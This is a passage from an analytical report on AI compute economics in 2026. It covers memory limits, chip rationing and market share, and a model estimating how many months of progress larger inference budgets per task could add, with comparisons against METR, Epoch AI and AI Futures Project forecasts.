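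*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) calls the result a memory capacity wall. Memory fills up before the chip has enough sessions to keep its other parts busy, so the arithmetic units and memory channels can both sit partly idle. Memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a model can write, is a separate problem.

Memory time, the amount of memory used multiplied by how long it is occupied, also grows faster than the length of the chain. If an agent starts with little context and keeps everything it writes, a chain with ten times as many tokens occupies ten times as much memory on average, for ten times as long, so it uses 100 times as much memory time. Software can avoid this by replacing old work with summaries, as AISI did in its tests, but the agent may then lose details it needs later.

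### How many agents the chips could run

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarises an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. With efficient open models, it could run billions.

In October, agents at OpenAI did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day. If those are hours of running time, each researcher had the equivalent of about 1.9 agents running around the clock. The memory shipped through 2027 could then support 17 million to 90 million people at that rate. Epoch AI estimates that the world has about 30 million software engineers, so the low end of that range would not cover all of them. If each person wanted ten times as many agents, the same memory could support 1.7 million to 9 million people.

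These counts are a poor guide to how much useful work the agents would do. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI alone had the compute for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. A calculation based on the human brain's supposed computing power gave about 100,000 workers, around 500 times fewer, as Epoch AI notes.

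### Rationing in 2026

By spring 2026, the leading AI companies were limiting use. According to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026), OpenAI dropped its Sora video model, partly to free up compute. It also introduced a $100-a-month plan and set daily limits on ChatGPT Plus to prevent very long sessions. Anthropic began metering tokens between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays. Google had already limited free access to Gemini 3 after demand surged in November 2025.

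Usage limits at one company don't prove a worldwide shortage. Developers commit to chips well before they know how many customers they will have, and Anthropic had bought cautiously. According to Tech Brew, Amodei reasoned that losing some customers for a while is better than going bankrupt because demand fell short. Kim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic was likely to suffer for underestimating demand.

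Rental prices are better evidence because they depend on all buyers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% by May. Chips normally lose value as better ones arrive, but SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel argued in March, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that Nvidia's H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier.

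Anthropic then rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2 from its rival xAI, for a total of up to $15 billion a year. AI Engineering Signal (2026), a newsletter, reports that the deal doubled Claude's usage limits. So at least some of the rationing came from a lack of chips, and a company willing to pay could relieve it within weeks by taking over another company's chips.

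In November, Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply. Zhu's index of customer prices was roughly level through July, while Anthropic's fast mode became much cheaper.

### Who gives way in a shortage

If developers raised prices until demand matched supply, buyers with valuable tasks would outbid buyers with less valuable ones. But even the valuable tasks would get less compute. Under the earlier budget formula, a buyer facing doubled prices would spend the same amount and get half as much compute.

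Suppose the total value of the tasks people bring to AI grows tenfold in a year while capacity grows 3.4-fold. If every task followed the formula, the price of compute would have to rise 2.9-fold, and each existing task would get about a third of its former compute. That would lower its chance of success by 14 percentage points with the slope from OpenAI's o1 chart, or by about 5 points with a slope of 0.1. People would stop using AI for some tasks altogether, because even the best budget at the new price would give too low a chance of success.

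Better software and smaller models would offset some or all of this. Epoch AI expects a shortage to push everyday users toward smaller models while companies reserve the largest ones for work such as coding. Those users might not notice much loss, since smaller models soon match today's best ones.

Developers have often chosen quotas instead of higher prices. A daily limit cuts off a programmer who is fixing an urgent fault after the same amount of use as somebody chatting for fun, unless the programmer can buy a more expensive plan or pay by the token. Developers may prefer quotas partly because they want to keep customers for later. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a second-hand summary of an interview with Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, says the company chooses not to use its pricing power to maximise short-term margins. It also says that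 after a price cut, use rose by far more than the cut alone would explain.

Rationing therefore cuts subscribers' large budgets first, because each extra hour of reasoning costs the developer money and brings in no extra revenue. Customers who pay by the token can keep large budgets if the work is worth the price.

### Training and inference compete for the same chips

A developer can serve more inference by training less. SemiAnalysis estimates that pre-training and post-training take 62% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute at the end of 2026, leaving 38% for serving customers and everything else. Moving half the training compute to inference would raise that 38% to 69%, about a 1.8-fold increase. The developer could do this only once, and it would delay the stronger models that can make use of larger budgets.

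RL competes especially directly with customers' agents for chips, since most of its chip time goes on generating attempts, and attempts at long agent tasks need the same memory-rich chips. The 4.6-fold growth in agentic capacity may therefore have helped developers run more RL attempts as well as serve more users. The 2.6-fold growth in peak arithmetic would then understate the growth in how much RL a developer could do. The gain is hard to estimate because RL also includes model updates, which depend more on arithmetic.

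Developers' own staff are also heavy users. Rao said that Anthropic could bring in billions of dollars more in revenue if it gave customers the compute its employees use to run its models. A developer that thinks coding agents speed up its research may keep increasing the agents' budgets while limiting how much customers can use.

However, a developer might need only a modest share of its chips to give its own research agents very large inference budgets. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027, a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its compute. That forecast depends on large efficiency gains and specialised inference chips.

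### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

The leading developers can still grow faster than the total supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. At the end of 2025, the world's working AI chips had the computing power of about 16 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million, Anthropic at least a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together with the AI labs inside Google and Meta, they probably used less than half the total. The rest ran open models, image and video generators, recommendation systems and other services.

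Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Computing power may not grow at the same rate as spending, though. Chips have been giving about 30% more performance per dollar each year, but rental prices rose by about as much in early 2026.

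Suppose two companies with 20% of the world's compute quadruple their own every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. Each year, this lets them multiply their compute per task by a third more than growth in the world's supply alone would allow. But their share can rise from 20% to 80% only once, which adds a factor of four in total. It also requires companies such as Google and Meta to give up chips that earn money elsewhere. Google says that about half its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business.

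Revenue growth makes the shift more plausible, because a company can afford to outbid others for chips when its revenue grows faster than its compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025, then more than tripled in the next quarter.

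### Getting more work from each chip

Smaller models could free up much more capacity than a change in who owns the chips. The chips could run 33 million to 171 million frontier agents, or billions of efficient open ones, which is at least ten times as many. Kimi K2.6, an open model, scored about as well as GPT-5 had eight months earlier. GPT-5.5's output tokens cost 7.5 times as much as Kimi K2.6's, though Epoch AI attributes part of that difference to profit margins.

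For routine work, developers can use this saving for longer reasoning or more attempts. It helps less with the hardest tasks, where a smaller model may stop benefiting from extra compute before it succeeds. A developer could still move easy requests to small models and use the freed chips for large budgets at the frontier. OpenAI already does this to some extent by having ChatGPT adjust its effort to each request.

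Gundlach and colleagues credited better algorithms with a roughly threefold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given score. If that carried over to all work, a 3.4-fold yearly increase in chip capacity would support about ten times as many tasks each year at the same quality. If tasks also grew tenfold, almost nothing would be left for larger budgets. If tasks only doubled, effective compute per task could grow fivefold. Growth in the number of tasks therefore matters more than any plausible error in the estimate of chip supply. Token counts are a poor measure of that growth, because they rise both when people bring more tasks and when each task gets a larger budget.

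### Memory, power and financing

Memory looks like the nearest hardware limit. High-bandwidth memory, the fast kind next to the processor, makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware reports that the memory maker Micron expects shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028. Wccftech's *Agentic AI Pushes CPUs to Pack 400 GB of Memory* reports that Samsung expects 2027 to be worse than 2026. Both companies benefit from high prices and so may overstate the shortage, but memory makers' new factories aren't running yet.

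Agents also need more CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run tests, open web pages and manage files. Quartz (2026) reports that AMD, which makes CPUs, sees the ratio moving from one CPU for every four or eight AI chips towards one for each. CPUs need memory too, so a memory shortage can limit agents even where AI chips are available.

Whether power will be a limit is more disputed. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, and the company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Dylan Patel argues that the United States can supply enough power, and he expects the machines that print chips to be the tightest limit by 2030. If he is right, there will be too few chips to fill additional data centres.

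Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip. Expanding OpenAI's capacity from 1.9 gigawatts to 12 would therefore cost about $380 billion, most of which its cloud suppliers would have to provide. Five of the largest cloud companies were on course to spend more on such projects in the third quarter of 2026 than their businesses generated in cash. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) still concludes, from a study of Anthropic's expansion, that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

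Financing becomes much harder once the leading developers have taken most of the world's chips, because their supply can then grow only as fast as total chip production. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold yearly growth in compute would then require investment to more than double every year, even with better chips. If investment were perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to exceed $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had already begun to accelerate the whole economy dramatically.

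## How many months of fast progress the extra spending could add

Recent frontier models cost about 3% of what people charge for the same work, so spending per task could rise about 33-fold before a person became cheaper. That increase would probably add two to ten months of progress at the recent pace, and buyers can make it only once. These figures come from this report's own calculation.

Suppose a model's time horizon *H* grows as spending per task *C* to the power *a*:

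*H* = *k* × *C*^*a*

where *k* depends on the model. Multiplying spending by *F* then multiplies the horizon by *F*^*a*. If the horizon normally doubles every *D* months, the extra spending is worth

months gained = *D* × *a* × log₂(*F*)

The table assumes a trend in which the time horizon doubles every four months. An exponent of 1 means that twice the money buys twice the task length, as it does with human labour. Greenblatt's illustrative figure for easily checked work, in which eight times the compute doubles the horizon, gives an exponent of 1/3. Ord put the saturation point where the exponent has fallen to 0.1. The last column stops at 13% of human cost, which is the best budget for a buyer whose success rate rises by 30 percentage points with each tenfold increase in spending.

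| Exponent *a* | Spending rises from 3% to 100% of human cost | Spending rises from 3% to 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 months | 8.5 months |
| 1/3 | 7 months | 3 months |
| 0.1 | 2 months | 0.8 months |

The best budget also depends on the exponent, *a*. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, the best budget for a task at the model's horizon is about 0.35 × *a* of the task's value. That comes to 12% of human cost when *a* is 1/3, close to the 13% in the table. When *a* is 0.1, it is only 3.5%, so buyers who already spend 3% have almost nothing to gain, perhaps two or three days of progress. With a lower exponent, each increase in spending adds less progress, and buyers stop increasing it sooner.

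The table is also too pessimistic because it compares both budgets with the wages for the original task, even though a person charges more for a longer task. Suppose a model does an eight-hour job for $24 and a person charges $800. If *a* is 1/3 from there on, the model and the person cost the same, roughly $4,600, at about 46 hours. By then the horizon has doubled two and a half times, which gives 10 months of fast progress instead of 7.

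With an exponent of 0.1, this correction adds only about a week. With an exponent of 1, the cost ratio never rises, so wages set no limit and the buyer can keep increasing spending until the curve flattens. But the 10-month figure requires 192 times the original spending. If all of it went into one chain of reasoning, a run that used to take an hour would take eight days.

### Why the exponent matters most

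Errors in the 3% figure have a modest effect because the calculation uses the logarithm of the headroom. If the true cost ratio is 9%, the gain at *a* = 1/3 falls from 7 months to 5. The assumed trend matters a little more. With the ratio at 3% and *a* still at 1/3, the gain is 5 months if the horizon doubles every three months and 12 if it doubles every seven. The exponent *a* matters most, since raising it from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the gain by ten.

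Three results from earlier sections give rough values for the exponent.

| Work | Increase in budget | Improvement | Implied *a* | Value of a 33-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's security tasks, strongest model | 20 times | Horizon 7 times longer | 0.65 | 13 months |
| METR's software tasks, GPT-5 | 24 times | Horizon 2.7 times longer | 0.31 | 6 months |
| NanoGPT speedrun, Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 times | Speed-up 1.15 times larger | 0.13 | 3 months |

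None of these exponents is a clean measurement. The earlier objections to AISI's small-budget scores and to Ord's use of METR's budget chart apply here too. The speedrun has no time horizon, so its exponent describes how the improvement in training speed grew with spending. Still, the values fall on both sides of 1/3, so 1/3 is a reasonable central guess for work that a computer can check. Most office work probably has a lower exponent.

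Comparing inference with training compute gives a similar estimate. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that using 10 times more training compute improves performance about as much as using 25 times more inference. At that rate, a 33-fold increase in inference is equivalent to a 12-fold increase in training compute, which takes about 22 months if training compute grows fourfold a year. If better methods contribute as much to progress as extra compute does, the gain is equivalent to about 11 months of progress. The gain is probably smaller on long, hard tasks, where models with more training get more from each token.

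The highest plausible exponents come from large software jobs that are easy and cheap to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) tentatively puts the 50% time horizon on such jobs at between a month and several years as of March 2026. That estimate assumes the agent can spend about as much as a person would cost, and it covers only jobs that need few new ideas. The agent writes a set of tests and uses them to keep improving its program, so it can recover from most bad decisions.

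This horizon is about 20 times as long as the one on METR's tasks. If the whole difference came from raising spending 33-fold, the exponent would be 0.85 and the gain 17 months. But Redwood Research attributes most of the difference to the kind of task. On an AI research problem where progress depended on finding good ideas, the same set-up did only as much as a strong professional could do in a few days to a little over a week.

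METR explains low exponents with an "apple-picking" model, in which an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement. A second run adds little because the first has already found most of those improvements. A person can still find other kinds, so the agent falls behind as the budget grows. The model also predicts that agents will do worse on programs that other agents have already optimised. If that is right, the exponent on a shared problem could fall as more people spend large budgets on it.

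### Growth after the one-time gain

If the exponent *a* is 1/3, a buyer who pays the full human price is about seven months ahead of one who pays 3% of it. A better model moves both buyers forward, but the lead stays at about seven months unless *a* rises. Extra spending therefore makes gains arrive earlier without permanently speeding up progress.

Extra spending could still offset a slowdown for a while. If progress from training falls to half its old pace once RL compute stops catching up, extra spending would have to supply the other six months of progress each year. At *a* = 1/3, that requires spending to grow 23-fold each year. The full headroom would last about 13 months, and the headroom up to 13% of human cost would last about 6. After that, progress would fall to half its old pace.

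The whole industry could not raise spending that fast, because there aren't enough chips. With the number of tasks doubling every year, compute per task would grow only about 1.7-fold. At *a* = 1/3, that is worth

4 × 1/3 × log₂(1.7) ≈ 1 month

of extra progress a year. It would be worth three months a year at *a* = 1 and about nine days at *a* = 0.1. At this rate, a 33-fold increase takes more than six and a half years.

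While the cost ratio is still rising, this gain of one month a year is mostly the seven-month gain spread over time, so adding the two would count much of the same progress twice. Once spending reaches its limit in dollars, compute per task for tasks of the same value can grow only as fast as compute gets cheaper. The recent 30% yearly gain in chip performance per dollar adds another half a month of progress a year at *a* = 1/3.

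A small group can use its spending headroom much sooner. Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer total hours than its people did, but by mid-August they worked about three times as many hours as its people. Even if most of that growth came from running more agents rather than spending more on each task, it suggests a developer could give a few important projects 33 times the usual budget without waiting years for new chips.

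### If new models make better use of long budgets

The one-time gain grows if each new model gets more from extra spending than the last. Raising the exponent from 1/3 to 1/2 increases the gain from 7 months to 10. With the correction for higher wages on longer tasks, the gain increases from 10 months to 20. A buyer already at the spending limit would get these extra months without spending more relative to the cost of a person.

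AISI's security tests suggest that this may be happening, since time horizons grew about 60% faster across models at the larger budget. If the horizon doubles every four months at that budget, it doubles every 6.4 months at the smaller one. The buyer with the larger budget then gains another four and a half months of fast progress over the other each year.

That could not continue for long under the simple formula. Because AISI's larger budget was 20 times the smaller one, the exponent would have to rise by about 0.26 a year, going from 0.65 to 1 in about 16 months. The two individual models for which AISI gives figures have implied exponents of about 0.60 and 0.65, a much smaller difference. The trend is a reason to expect some improvement, but a poor basis for adding four months to every future year.

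Some of the improvement may come from better scaffolds, the software around the model. Redwood Research found that agents tended to stop before trying difficult improvements and often set poor priorities. Its scaffold made up for much of this by telling them to continue and by having them do projects more thoroughly than necessary, which used more compute. Developers can improve scaffolds even if RL compute grows slowly.

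Training models to use very large budgets well is harder. Redwood Research expects that developers generally won't be able to run RL attempts as large as the biggest jobs customers give to agents. They would have to train on smaller jobs and hope the skills carry over to larger ones, though Redwood thinks getting them to carry over may not be very difficult. If the skills carry over, the exponent could keep rising after training-compute parity. Otherwise, larger budgets will reach the saturation point sooner on the tasks that need them.

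If an agent's returns to extra spending fell no faster than a person's, the human-cost limit would disappear. METR notes that its expenditure horizon would then no longer be well defined, because people would not become the better choice at any budget. It adds that if this held across frontier AI research, that research would count as automated under many definitions. Spending would instead be limited by waiting time and the supply of chips.

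### Why the effect depends on past spending

The calculation so far assumes that the cost ratio stayed roughly constant while horizons doubled every four months, so raising the ratio adds progress on top of that trend. If rising ratios instead produced part of the trend, further increases only sustain it, and progress slows when the ratio stops rising.

For example, suppose the ratio had been tripling every year and *a* is 1/3. After allowing for the higher wages on longer tasks, each doubling of the ratio lengthens the horizon by half a doubling. The tripling would contribute about 0.8 of a doubling a year, out of a total of three. Once the ratio could rise no further, the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from 4 months to 5.4. If *a* were 1/2, it would lengthen to 8.5 months.

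Redwood's flat cost ratio supports treating extra spending as an addition, but this may not hold over a longer period. Ord estimates that over seven years, the number of parameters in models grew 4,000-fold and the number of tokens used per task grew about 100,000-fold. Together, these increases imply up to 400 million times as much computation per task, while the time horizon rose only a few thousandfold, from seconds to hours.

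Computation would have had to become about 100,000 times cheaper to keep the cost ratio constant over those years. That seems unlikely, even allowing for newer models that use only some of their parameters for each token. The ratio probably rose a lot from an extremely low level, mostly before the period that matters for the four-month trend. Extrapolations from the full seven years may therefore include a contribution from spending that is not visible in the recent data.

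### What the forecasts assume about spending

In early 2026, Ord expected AI progress to slow perhaps a little that year and noticeably from 2027 onward. He thought RL compute could still grow about tenfold before reaching parity, and that developers could afford roughly another tenfold increase after that. He also expected new chips and better methods to help.

If progress from training halved at the start of 2027, rising inference spending could offset the slowdown until about the middle of that year with spending per task capped at 13% of human cost, or until early 2028 with a cap of 100%. These dates assume an exponent of 1/3 and enough chips for the buyers. Scores on a test that ignores cost could therefore keep improving at the old pace for a year after Ord's slowdown began.

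Redwood's cost analysis suggests shorter timelines. If the cost ratio has stayed at about 3%, developers have not yet used this source of progress, and spending more can only help models reach a given time horizon sooner. But this conclusion comes from comparing the same models with larger and smaller budgets. It doesn't show that progress will be faster than before, because slower growth in RL compute could delay progress by more months than the extra spending saves.

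The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, accounts for spending less directly. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading developer would keep even if it had to dismiss all its human software engineers to do so, so an agent that could replace them only at an impractical cost would presumably not qualify. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

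AI Futures Project's August 2026 model relies on effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in methods. The group says the model can use time horizons, company revenue or coding uplift (how much AI speeds up software engineers) to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Larger inference budgets can affect all three measures without any increase in effective compute. The group acknowledges that the revenue method leaves out changes in the share of compute that goes to inference, and it tries to allow for this when it chooses the other numbers.

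One adjustment in the coding method does resemble extra spending. The full model's median estimate is that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 32-fold speed-up. Kokotajlo uses 20-fold in a simpler version, partly because developers can use AI for coding tasks that it does less efficiently than people. He assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months. Lowering the requirement from 32 to 20 therefore brings the milestone forward by

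5 × log₂(31/19) ≈ 3.5 months

This is close to the gain from raising spending to 13% of human cost at *a* = 1/3. The agreement is partly a coincidence, since coding uplift and time horizon measure different things. Still, it suggests that allowing inefficient use of AI changes this forecast by months rather than years.

### What recent trend data can test

METR's data can't show whether growth in time horizons has slowed since spring 2026, because METR trusts its measurements only up to 16 hours. Globaia, which publishes charts of AI trends, puts the frontier horizon at about 17 hours in April 2026 and gives METR's doubling time since 2023 as 129 days.

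The last well-measured models also look slightly different at 50% and 80% success rates. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 was a little above the trend at 50% success but on it or slightly below at 80%. He estimates a 50% horizon of about 40 hours for Claude Mythos Preview from its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. METR's tests couldn't confirm that estimate because their longest task takes 30 hours.

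The capabilities index has no such ceiling and shows no slowdown. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra the top score of 166 in September 2026, and by November, according to Globaia, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174. At the rate of 15 points a year that the AI Futures Project used in August, that eight-point rise is about six months of progress in two months. However, one model is not enough to establish a new trend. Epoch AI also recalculates the whole index as it adds results, which can move older scores by a few points.

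METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic provides stronger evidence of acceleration. As Globaia summarises it, scores for Anthropic's models rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards. METR judges overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier pace, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Including other companies' models in the benchmark trend reduces the speed-up to 1.4 times.

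METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI helping researchers, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. That figure is a rough guess, and Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But if it is even approximately right, better research methods could offset some of the loss from slower growth in RL compute. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, which makes the slowdown Ord expects less likely to begin early in 2027.

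These results don't refute Ord's forecast, since nearly all of the period it covers is still to come. They also don't show how much of the progress came from larger inference budgets. The capabilities index combines each model's benchmark results into one score without adjusting for the cost of the run, and record scores on several benchmarks have required rapidly rising spending.

Globaia reports that the AI Futures Project, in its November update, used METR's finding to estimate that AI by itself was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. All six of the project's forecasters now expect that, unless someone deliberately slows development, 2027 will bring an AI that does all of a company's coding and matches the best human researchers' judgment. METR's data are consistent with either a one-time jump in pace or a loop in which each improvement speeds up the next, and the 2027 forecast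 depends heavily on which is happening.

Faster progress would also make the extra spending less important. If time-horizon growth sped up in line with METR's estimate, to a doubling every two months, raising spending from 3% to 100% of human cost at *a* = 1/3 would give a buyer the same improvement as waiting a little over three months for better models, rather than seven.
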